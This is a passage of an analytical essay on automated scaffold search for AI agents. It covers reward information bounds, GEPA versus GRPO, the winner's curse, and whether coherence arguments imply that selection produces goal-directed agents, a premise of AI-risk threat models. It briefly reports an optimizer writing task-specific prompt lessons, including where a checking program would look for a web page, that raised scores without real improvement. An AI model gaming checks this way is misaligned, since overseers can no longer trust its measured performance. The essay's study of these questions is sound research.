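*LoRA Without Regret* started an argument among machine learning researchers, and *sft v rl* (2025) collects part of it and works through the mathematics. One correction in the essay lowers the bit count for a problem with one correct answer, drawn at random from a list, that a model guesses K times. At most one of the distinct guesses can be right, so the rewards can only identify the right guess or show that all of them were wrong. That gives at most K + 1 possibilities, or log₂(K + 1) bits. Thinking Machines' mathematics run used 32 attempts on each of about 10,000 problems, so it would yield about 5 bits per problem, or 50,000 in total, instead of 320,000. The calculation counts only information about the answer, but a model may also learn which methods work by comparing its attempts.

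Another reply is that rare successes carry more information. Ahmad Beirami, first author of the best-of-n paper, argued that a correct example contains log₂(1/α) bits if the model had a chance α of producing it. An expert's solution that the model would find once in a million attempts therefore contains 19.9 bits. A model that has to find the solution itself needs about a million attempts, nearly all failures, so it averages far less than one bit per attempt. The reply shows that expert demonstrations can be more informative, but it doesn't raise the limit on what a model can learn from its own attempts. It may still explain why a rare success should change the weights more than a common one.

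Denser rewards raise the limit. Susan Zhang pointed out that the one-bit figure applies to a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of an attempt. *sft v rl* shows that a reward for each of T tokens can provide up to T bits, and so could separate checks on the steps of a long task. Thinking Machines agrees that the limit isn't fundamental to reinforcement learning, and notes that an algorithm that also learns to predict its environment might get much more information from each episode. A scaffold search could also use denser scores by recording every test a program fails instead of one result per task.

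### Why so few bits can be enough

Morris and colleagues tested how little a model has to store to improve through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 grade-school math problems, but adjusted only 13 numbers, which together controlled small changes throughout the network. Those numbers took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent, and with 120 numbers it reached 95 percent. When they instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, still adjusting 13 numbers, accuracy reached only 83 percent.

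With four attempts per problem and three passes through the data, the rewards could have provided about 90,000 bits, but 208 bits were enough for most of the improvement. Some of that improvement was probably superficial. The paper also reports a GSM8K score of 88 percent for the same untrained model under different settings, so part of the rise from 76 percent may reflect the format of the answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Models from another family, Llama, needed larger updates, and all the experiments were in mathematics.

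The likely explanation is that a reward contains few bits, but those bits depend on success at the task. Pretraining provides information about the next word in every kind of text, and only a small part of it helps with a particular task. Morris and colleagues add that repeated attempts help separate useful features from irrelevant ones, because whatever leads to success keeps appearing alongside high rewards while irrelevant features average out. Imitation provides no such comparison, so the model has to treat the incidental wording of a solution as equally important as the reasoning.

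This works only when the model is already close to succeeding. Raising the frequency of a good method from one attempt in ten to nine in ten takes little information, but learning English from pass-or-fail rewards would take a vast amount. Programs that learned video games from rewards alone had to use those rewards to learn how to interpret the screen, and they needed far more practice than a person. Developers now often train language models on examples resembling the target tasks before reinforcement learning, so that at least some attempts succeed.

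Scaffold search starts with a base model that can already do many of the tasks and a proposer that can already write software, so its few bits of selection can achieve more than they would if it started from random programs.

### What the proposer supplies and what selection supplies

Selecting a scaffold with only a few bits doesn't limit how organized it can be. A developer needs just one bit to choose a chess engine over a program that moves at random, even though the engine may contain decades of work that the choice didn't supply. Similarly, if one proposal in 60 is an elaborate planner that pursues a single goal in every situation, a search of 60 candidates has a fair chance of finding it.

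To see where the organization comes from, let G be the set of scaffolds that are at least as good as some standard. Each P below is the probability of getting a scaffold in G, by making random edits, by taking a single proposal, or by running the whole search. Then

log₂ [P(search) / P(random)] = log₂ [P(proposer) / P(random)] + log₂ [P(search) / P(proposer)].

The first term on the right is the proposer's contribution, which comes from its knowledge of code and tasks. The second is the contribution from selection, which is at most log₂ n bits for a single choice among n independent proposals.

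Suppose, using invented numbers, that adding a certain 60-character command improves a scaffold. An ordinary keyboard has 95 printable characters, so random typing has a one in 95⁶⁰ chance of producing the command, an improbability of about 394 bits. If a billion other commands would work equally well, the figure drops to about 364 bits. If one in 60 proposals contains a working command, the proposer supplies about 358 of those bits, and selection among 60 candidates supplies fewer than six. The proposer's share depends heavily on the baseline. It would be smaller if the baseline were random edits that at least produced working programs, though selection's share would stay the same.

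Yudkowsky similarly argues that people are unimpressed by a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it, because they judge difficulty relative to their own intelligence. A scaffold edit that takes Claude one attempt looks like almost no optimization relative to Claude's abilities, but a great deal relative to random typing.

Execution traces complicate the split because they change what the proposer writes. When Lee and colleagues gave the proposer raw traces, the median candidate improved by about 16 points. Most of this gain belongs to the proposer's term, even though much of the information came from the search.

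Selection theorems apply only to the part of the optimization that comes from selection. They describe what agents will be like if some process keeps those that succeed in a class of environments, and they contain no assumptions about what a language model tends to write. A proposer may well write coherent agents because it has read a great deal of software and decision theory, but a selection theorem would not explain their coherence. A theorem might apply to the training that produced the proposer, but that training selected for predicting text and solving problems, and the theorem's conclusion would be about the proposer, not the agents it writes.

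The limit on selection does matter for properties that the proposer almost never produces. If only one sequence of 20 edits in a trillion led to a coherent agent, the 20-round search could raise the chance of getting one to at most 0.35 percent, even if coherence won every comparison. The limit would be no obstacle if one sequence in a thousand did. So the amount of selection needed to get a coherent agent depends on how often the proposer writes one without selection.

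### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared a search over text with reinforcement learning. Their system, GEPA, changes only an agent's prompts, not its weights or control program. In each round, it picks a candidate set of prompts from its pool, runs the agent with them on a few training tasks, and gives the traces, scores and any written feedback to a language model, which rewrites one prompt. If the new candidate does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a validation set that the language model doesn't see. When the search ends, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

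The baseline was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO adjusted a small set of added weights and used 24,000 rollouts (complete scored runs) on each task. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adjusting all the weights and got a similar result.

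| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, following detailed instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
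| AIME-2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA raised the average score by 9.6 points and GRPO by 3.7. Most of the difference comes from the two tasks that involve finding documents, where GEPA's prompts explained what to search for next. GRPO scored higher on AIME, and the gap on LiveBench-Math was under a point. The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts is based only on the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its best IFBench prompt. GEPA's full rollout budgets were 3 to 13 times smaller than GRPO's.

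GEPA used most of those rollouts for validation, where scores served only to choose among candidates. It found its best prompts after learning from only 79 to 737 training rollouts. On four tasks, it matched GRPO's best validation score after 102, 32, 6 and 179 training rollouts. Six pass-or-fail results would contain at most six bits, so the scores can't have supplied much of the improvement. It must have come mainly from the language model's existing knowledge and the text it was given. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This suggests that the Qwen3 8B prompts contained useful advice about the tasks, not just tricks for one model.

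Selection still affected performance when Agrawal and colleagues varied only the rule for choosing which candidate to modify. Always modifying the candidate with the best average score raised average performance on four tasks by 6.1 points, and keeping a pool of the four best raised it by 5.1. GEPA's own rule, which samples among candidates that each have the top score on at least one validation task, raised it by 12.4. Always choosing the best candidate is the narrowest rule, but it led the search to keep modifying one good prompt without improving it, so more selection per round can produce a worse agent.

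GEPA's higher scores don't show that it applied more pressure than GRPO. If every task had been pass or fail, GRPO would have received up to 24,000 bits of feedback on each and GEPA an average of about 3,900, yet GEPA improved the scores more. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen with more training. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts for GRPO, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used more than 200 times as many as their GRPO run. A method that starts with good advice should lead early, but GRPO may catch up with many more rollouts.

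The comparison matters to the coherence argument mainly because it shows that a large gain in score need not come from strong selection, and so is not by itself evidence of pressure towards coherence. GEPA made large gains with little feedback from scores, because a language model read a few failures and wrote better instructions.

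## Whether the selected scaffold is better or only scored higher by luck

Choosing the best of 60 scaffolds applies up to 5.9 bits of selection to the score, which depends partly on luck. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Part of the selection therefore favors lucky candidates rather than better ones. Whether premise 2 holds depends on how large the effect of luck is compared with the real differences between candidates.

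### How far luck can lift a score

Suppose a search runs each candidate once on 89 tasks, and each attempt has a 75 percent chance of success. If the tasks are independent draws, the score has a standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and its long-run average) of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 89) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. The luckiest of 60 equally good candidates would on average score about 2.3 standard errors too high. It would look more than 10 points better than it is, although the search had nothing to choose between.

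This overstates the noise, because real tasks differ in difficulty, and a task that every attempt passes or every attempt fails adds no randomness. If only 20 of the 89 tasks are uncertain, each with a 50% chance of passing, the standard error is √(20 × 0.25) / 89, or 2.5 points, and the luckiest of 60 looks about 6 points better than it is. That is probably closer to real searches. In one of the Terminal-Bench searches by Miyai and colleagues, 21 to 23 tasks at each stage had success rates between one-third and two-thirds across the attempts so far.

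Larger benchmarks are noisy too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the model always pick its most likely next word. Some of the variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors and delays in the environment among the causes.

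Luck of this size could explain part of some published gains, such as the 7.3-point rise in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. If ten equally good scaffolds were each run twice, the highest-scoring one would look roughly 3 to 5 points better than it is.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a formula for how much of an apparent advantage survives selection:

R = h² × S.

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, for example in weight. R, the response, is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that they pass on. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply the equation to loops in which a language model proposes edits and a program keeps those that score better. For a scaffold search, S is the winner's measured lead over the average candidate and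 R is its true lead. The place of heritability goes to the reliability of the score,

h² = s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true performance and e is the standard error of a score.

Suppose the true performance of 60 candidates has a standard deviation of 2 points. The breeder's equation then gives these results for the winner:

| Standard error of a score | Reliability | Measured lead | True lead | Same true lead with exact scores |
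| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 4.6 points | 4.6 points | Best of 60 (5.9 bits) |
| 2.5 points | 0.39 | 7.4 points | 2.9 points | Best of 8 (3 bits) |
| 4.6 points | 0.16 | 11.6 points | 1.8 points | Best of 3 or 4 (2 bits or less) |

When the scoring error is largest, choosing among 60 candidates improves the agent no more than choosing among three or four with exact scores. The winner also appears to lead by 11.6 points when its true lead is 1.8, an exaggeration known as the winner's curse.

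Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse by letting small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying text and solving mathematics problems. In each round of this loop, the model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed selection set. They also scored the instructions on 600 problems that the loop never used. When they picked winners on 16 problems, the true lead was 1 to 51 percent of the measured lead, depending on the model and task. In a pre-registered experiment, the final score on the selection set exceeded accuracy on unused problems by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 problems, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

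Scaffold searches usually start from good scaffolds, so the loops that started from good instructions are the closest comparison. With 16 selection problems, the reported gains for these loops were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but accuracy on unused problems fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. With 256 problems, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8. Each average covers only four runs, and Hu and Tang didn't test agents that use tools over many steps. Such agents add more randomness, which would probably inflate the reported gains further.

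An experiment by Miyai and colleagues suggests that a search can do well even when its scores rank the candidates very poorly. They ran text classification searches that scored each of 60 scaffolds on 8 examples instead of 130, then rescored all the candidates from one search on the full 130. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Yet the scaffolds that these searches chose solved 47.6 percent of held-out examples on average, compared with 48.6 percent for full scoring and 41.6 percent for the better starting scaffold. Most of the improvement remained despite nearly useless rankings, as one would expect if it came from the proposer's edits and not from selection among them.

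### What it takes to detect one point

If two candidates each make n attempts with a success rate near 75 percent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.1875 / n). A common threshold for ruling out chance is two standard errors. A true difference of one percentage point equals two standard errors when n is 15,000, or about 170 passes through 89 tasks. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of the threshold half the time, because it is as likely to be below the true difference as above it. Detecting the difference four times in five takes about 30,000 attempts per candidate.

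Miyai and colleagues paid about 13 cents per attempt with GPT-5.6 Luna. At that price, 15,000 attempts per candidate would cost about $2,000, and a search of 60 candidates would cost about $118,000.

A paired comparison needs fewer attempts. It runs both candidates on the same tasks and compares them task by task, so tasks that both pass or both fail cancel out. Hu and Tang give the variance of the difference per task as

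v = q − Δ²,

where q is the probability that the two results differ and Δ is the true difference in success rate. Without pairing, the corresponding variance is 0.375. In Hu and Tang's experiments v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, so detecting one point at two standard errors would take between 1,200 and 8,000 problems.

Pairing removes differences in task difficulty, but not the luck of individual attempts. If both candidates have a 50 percent chance of solving each of 20 tasks out of 89, their results will differ on about 11 percent of all tasks by chance. Detecting a one-point difference then takes about 4,500 attempts per candidate, or 50 passes through the benchmark, while published searches on this benchmark typically make one or two. If the 20 uncertain tasks were known in advance, a search could run only those and need about 1,000 attempts per candidate. Task-CoEvolve's weighted sampling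 is a step toward this.

Running more attempts also doesn't correct errors that shift a whole batch of scores. Tian, Hu and colleagues (*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, 2026) found that an unchanged agent's average score could move by up to 5 points between nights, even with the same software serving the model. They therefore compared scaffolds within a single night wherever they could.

### Scaffold search against repeated attempts

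A real gain on the search tasks can be useless elsewhere, because an edit may contain the solution to one particular task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues looked for this kind of overfitting. They also asked whether scaffold search achieves more than using the same budget for extra attempts.

Each method in the comparison was allowed five attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and returns one of them. Sequential refinement makes the attempts one after another, using a summary of the previous attempt as a guide. Scaffold search runs five successive scaffolds on all the tasks. It uses the system from *Agentic Harness Engineering* without the component that looks up existing scaffolds. Harness scaling instead rewrites the scaffold separately for each task. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4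 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the right-hand column, the methods could use the unit tests that check whether a task has been solved.

| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Scaffold search | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Scaffold search scores lowest of the four methods in both columns, but neither comparison is quite fair to it. With unit tests, parallel sampling could pick out a passing attempt, so its 82.0 percent is the share of tasks that at least one of five attempts solved. Someone with a new task seldom has the tests that define success. The search's 69.7 percent is the success rate of a single attempt, and it rises to 79.0 percent if any pass among its five attempts counts. Without unit tests, the search had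 no scores to select by and returned its last scaffold, so that column doesn't test selection. The matched budgets also don't account for reuse. A better scaffold would help on every later task with only one attempt at each, while parallel sampling needs five attempts at every new task.

A separate experiment with held-out tasks bears more directly on premise 2. It searched for scaffolds on 45 tasks, picked the winner on 10 validation tasks and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2 percent with both the original scaffold and the winner. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the budget for Opus didn't help. Its success rate was 63.3 percent before the search and 63.0 percent after. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the search strongly overfits its training tasks.

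They may be right, but the experiment is too small to establish it. With two runs on 34 tasks for each of three models, the average change has a standard error of between about 2 and 5 points, depending on how many tasks have uncertain outcomes, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of several points. Ten validation tasks are also too few to pick the best scaffold reliably, since one attempt at each gives a standard error of up to 15 points. On the full benchmark, where the search could use the same tasks for training and testing, it had raised the success rate of a single attempt by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose.

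### Scaffolds written for a single game

Wang, Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result on long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Agents score higher if they complete levels in few actions compared with people. The agent could take up to 2,000 actions in each of 25 public games. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could add notes while playing, and 77.5 when it could also add tools and written procedures. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 with the fixed scaffold to 38.2 with all three additions.

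This gain is too large to be luck. Opus scored higher on 19 of the 25 games and lower on 4, and the average rise of 34 points has a standard error of about 7. One game shows how writing programs raised scores. GPT-5.6 Terra had to compare small symbols, which it misread. With notes alone, it was still on the second level after 1,415 actions. When it could write programs, it wrote one that extracted each symbol's pixels and matched symbols that were rotated or reflected copies of each other, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

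The gains were smaller on five tasks from another benchmark, EdgeBench, in which the agent writes and improves a program that plays a game. With a 12-hour budget, average scores rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

These scaffolds were specific to the games. In ARC-AGI-3, Opus wrote about 11 tools per game, often for the layout of one level, and the experiment didn't test them on other games. The agent wrote a tool, used it and revised it if it failed, with feedback after every action. The experiment is good evidence that scaffold edits can make an agent much better at a task. But no search chose among scaffolds by score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search can detect small differences between them.

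### Optimizing the same agent twice

Developers may optimize a deployed agent again whenever new failures appear. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) asked in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* whether the gains from one round of optimization persist and grow in the next. All three work at RELAI.ai, which sells the method that performed best in their study.

Three methods, GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL, each had 200 runs to improve an agent running GPT-5.5 on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each method then had another 200 runs to improve its agent on those 12 tasks and ten new ones, 22 in total. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that makes the agent worse at tasks it could already solve. Each agent attempted every task twice.

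| Agent | 12 tasks, after round one | 22 tasks, after round one | 22 tasks, after round two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not optimized | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 56.8% (25 of 44) | 56.8% (25 of 44) |
| GEPA | 70.8% (17 of 24) | 54.5% (24 of 44) | 72.7% (32 of 44) |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% (16 of 24) | 68.2% (30 of 44) | 59.1% (26 of 44) |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% (19 of 24) | 72.7% (32 of 44) | 77.3% (34 of 44) |

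The paper concludes that gains compounded only for RELAI-VCL, because GEPA overfitted the first tasks and Meta-Harness stalled in round two. But GEPA had only one fewer successful attempt than the original agent, and Meta-Harness had four fewer between rounds. The standard error of a difference between two agents with 44 attempts each is about 10 percentage points, so we can't rank the three methods from the table.

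The paper also claims that only RELAI-VCL transferred positively to unseen tasks, but its figures contradict this. After round one, Meta-Harness beat the original agent by 11.4 points on the 22 tasks. Subtracting the results on the first 12 tasks shows that Meta-Harness succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the new tasks, RELAI-VCL in 13 and the original agent in 10.

The text of GEPA's prompts is better evidence of overfitting than the scores are. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in round one and 195 in round two, and much of the new text was lessons named after individual tasks. One lesson gave the location where the checking program would probably look for a web page. Such an edit can raise the score without making the agent better at other tasks. Meta-Harness's edits contained nothing specific to a task. In round one, for example, it improved how the scaffold detects that a command has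 finished.

### Gains that hold on new tasks

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a pattern in earlier work where searches memorize their training tasks and the gains shrink or vanish elsewhere. Its own search draws each batch of tasks from five benchmarks, so an edit has to work on all of them. But searches on a single kind of task can also produce scaffolds that transfer. The Meta-Harness scaffolds, for example, transferred to new datasets and base models.

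Tian and colleagues found larger held-out gains and handled noise more carefully. They ran every candidate four times on 48 travel-planning tasks and treated differences below 3.5 points as noise. After accepting an edit, they measured the new scaffold again from scratch, so that a lucky score didn't become the standard for the next round. On 72 held-out tasks, the evolved scaffold raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 16 to 30 out of 100 and a 9-billion-parameter model's from 32 to 44. A search on web navigation tasks raised the score by 9 points on 117 unseen tasks.

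For the smaller planning model, much of the gain came from reducing how often runs failed by repeating the same action or using up their steps. These failures fell from 64 to 37 percent of runs on the search tasks. On held-out tasks, the agent delivered a complete plan in 90 percent of runs, up from 55. There was a lot of room for improvement because the fault initially affected most runs. But across nine planning searches with various models, only four gained clearly more than the noise on the search tasks.

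*HarnessBank* (2026) reports gains on held-out tasks in six comparisons, and paired tests showed that each gain was larger than chance would readily explain. The search picked its winner on training tasks and scored it once on the held-out ones, so the winner's curse can't inflate these results. A held-out test still has to be large enough to distinguish a real gain from luck. *DarwinX* (2026) reports that its evolved agent beat Claude Code by 68.3 to 65.9 percent, but the test had only 41 unseen tasks with one attempt at each, so the lead was a single task.

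### How small a difference a search can act on

Premise 2 holds for large differences in performance and fails for small ones, at least in searches of the published size. Suppose half of 60 candidates have an inconsistent habit that lowers their true performance by one point, and true performance otherwise varies by about 2 points, as in the earlier example. The highest scorer would have a 61 to 67 percent chance of lacking the habit, depending on which of the two standard errors applies, compared with 50 percent for a candidate picked at random. That chance would be 51 or 52 percent if the habit lowered performance by a tenth of a point, and above 90 percent if it lowered performance by five points.

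More rounds would give selection more chances to remove a one-point habit, but only if the proposer kept producing versions without it. They would also give harmful edits more chances to be accepted. Hu and Tang consider a loop in which every proposed edit is equally harmful and each round uses fresh tasks. The loop accepts an edit whenever luck raises the score by more than the harm lowers it, so the agent gets steadily worse while every accepted edit looks like an improvement. Population geneticists describe a similar process in which slightly harmful mutations spread by chance.

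Detecting small differences between scaffolds is hard mainly because of the cost of running enough tests. A company whose agent handles millions of requests could compare two scaffolds on 15,000 of them if it could score the results reliably. Benchmark searches with one or two runs per task use far fewer runs, so they are likely to remove an inconsistency only if it lowers the score by several points or the proposer identifies it in the traces.

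## What coherence arguments prove and what incoherence must cost

Whether a scaffold search removes an incoherent habit therefore depends largely on how much the habit lowers scores. Premise 3 is that incoherent behaviour does lower scores on the tasks used. People usually support this premise with money pumps and theorems about expected utility, but neither shows how large the loss is.

### Inconsistent prices

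Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) follows a woman called Alice through three trades.

| Step | Trade | Apples left | Oranges left | Apples per orange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | None | 8 | 1 | |
| 1 | Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 |

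Alice ends with the same number of oranges and three fewer apples. If she likes apples at all, she would have been better off not trading, whatever an orange is worth to her. She lost the apples because she bought oranges for four apples each and sold them for two and three. No single value for an orange, measured in apples, could have led her to make all three trades.

Inconsistent prices can also cause losses when nobody is trading. The essay describes a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He could buy a dialysis machine for $100,000 and save three lives, or pay $1 million for a liver transplant and save one. If he funds the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves one life where he could have saved 30. To save the most lives, he has to act as if he had a fixed price per life, except when an option costs more than he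 has left.

This is the best support for premise 3, because agents in scaffold searches have limited budgets too. A coding agent might use 40 steps on a check that finds a fault once in a hundred tasks, and skip a two-step check that finds one in ten. The first check takes an average of 4,000 steps per fault found and the second takes 20, so the agent could find more faults with fewer steps by switching. But the argument only requires the agent to be consistent in how it uses steps to pass tests. It could still be inconsistent about anything that doesn't affect the tests.

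### What the axioms rule out

Expected utility theory extends this kind of consistency to gambles. The table lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms in symbols, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). X ≽ Y means the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and pX + (1 − p)Z is a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

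| Axiom | Condition | A coding agent that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Won't rank a fast program against a safe one, even after the fast one becomes slightly faster |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Replaces the first library with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the first |
| Independence | X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every p above 0 | Prefers one repair to another, but reverses its choice when both face the same chance of a server failure |
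| Continuity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, some p makes Y exactly as good as pX + (1 − p)Z | Accepts no chance of deleting a user's files, however small, for any gain in speed |

If preferences satisfy all four, the utility function that represents them is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. The agent in the last row has no such utility function, but many users would be glad to have that agent.

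Each axiom needs its own argument that violating it leads to a loss. For Independence, Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that most people make inconsistently. They prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but they prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $1 million be 1 and that of $5 million be v. The first preference requires 1 > 0.9v and the second requires 0.45v > 0.5, so v would have to be both below and above 1.11.

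To turn this into a money pump, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects either the $1 million prize or the 90 percent chance of $5 million. It starts on the $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether the player gets the selected option, which halves her chance of winning either prize. Before the toss, she therefore prefers the $5 million gamble and pays a penny to move the switch. If she wins the toss, the $1 million becomes certain again, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to where it started, losing two cents in total.

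A player who looked ahead would keep the first penny, because she would know she was going to move the switch back. Philosophers therefore look for series of offers that an agent would accept even if it knew all of them in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson gives what he considers compelling arguments of this kind for Completeness, Transitivity and a version of Independence, and a weaker one for Continuity. But as *There are no coherence theorems* points out, his arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness.

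Even if all these arguments succeed, each shows only that some possible series of choices would leave the agent worse off by its own preferences. The agent may never face that series, since few benchmarks charge agents to swap one library for another. Even if it does, the loss may be small, or the scorer may not count it.

### Whether coherence rules anything out

Yudkowsky concludes that if we can't see a powerful agent wasting things it wants, we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer. He adds that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, and that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments rather than proofs.

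Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence arguments rule out no behaviour, because every behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but she hasn't been exploited if she wanted to visit Paris. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes the problem more generally. An agent that prefers b to a, c to b and a to c has cyclic preferences, but the cycle disappears if "a when the alternative was b" and "a when the alternative was c" are counted as different outcomes. Some philosophers therefore think that the axioms need a further principle about which differences an agent may reasonably care about.

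In scaffold search, a difference between agents matters only if it changes the score. Tests usually give two identical files the same result, however the agent arrived at them. An agent that rewrites a function five times and ends up where it started may be coherent, if that is the history it wanted, but it will still fail the task if it runs out of steps. One reply to Shah makes a similar argument, that training which rewards later outcomes would eliminate preferences for going in circles. That is plausible, but such training would also eliminate any other consistent preference that lowers the score. Scaffold search selects against failing tasks, and incoherence is only one possible cause of failure.

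Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviours more likely without making any impossible. She imagines an assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. Someone could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence first. But if the assistant actually wants good memberships and low prices, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

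Grace suggests this pressure could work in three ways. Agents could reform their own preferences, designers or selection procedures could produce more coherent agents, or coherent agents could outcompete the rest. Scaffold search is an example of the second, but Grace develops only the first and says she hasn't thought the others through. She also says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It can't be very strong in humans, who still make inconsistent choices in the Allais problem.

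AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also mainly by Grace, concedes that the pressure toward coherence may be so weak that it often doesn't matter. To become more coherent without outside help, an agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make it a priority, want to become coherent because of that loss, and be able to change its preferences. In scaffold search, the proposer and the scoring program carry out most of these steps for the agent. AI Impacts adds that an outside party may have no interest in the agent's coherence beyond making the agent's preferences match that party's own. A developer running a scaffold search mainly wants a higher score and has no reason to fix an inconsistency that doesn't affect the score.

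Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Grace's essay that the concept itself isn't clear enough. Shah's objection still applies if observers infer preferences from behaviour, and nobody has a good account of preferences as internal features of an agent. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character. One could prove theorems about health points, and people do die of too much damage, but health points still aren't a well-defined property of a human body. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such a number would still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might, but thought it would be a bad guide to designing an artificial liver.

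Ngo's objection is especially hard to answer for composite agents, because a preference for short programs could come from the model's weights, a line in the prompt, an old note in memory or a rule in the control program. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests avoiding the problem by calling a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximizing expected utility. A robot that only twitches fails this test, because a program that prints "twitch" is shorter. Shah doubted that a definition based on the observer's best model could support claims about danger, since many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something. Premise 3 doesn't depend on this dispute, because a developer can run the same agent with and without an inconsistent habit and compare the scores without deciding where its preferences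 are.

### Incomplete preferences

*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Several of the cited results are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. For example, someone who gives heads a 60 percent chance and tails a 70 percent chance will trade one apple for 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands, because they value that return at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents must maximize expected utility. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance a positive chance. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete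 and transitive.

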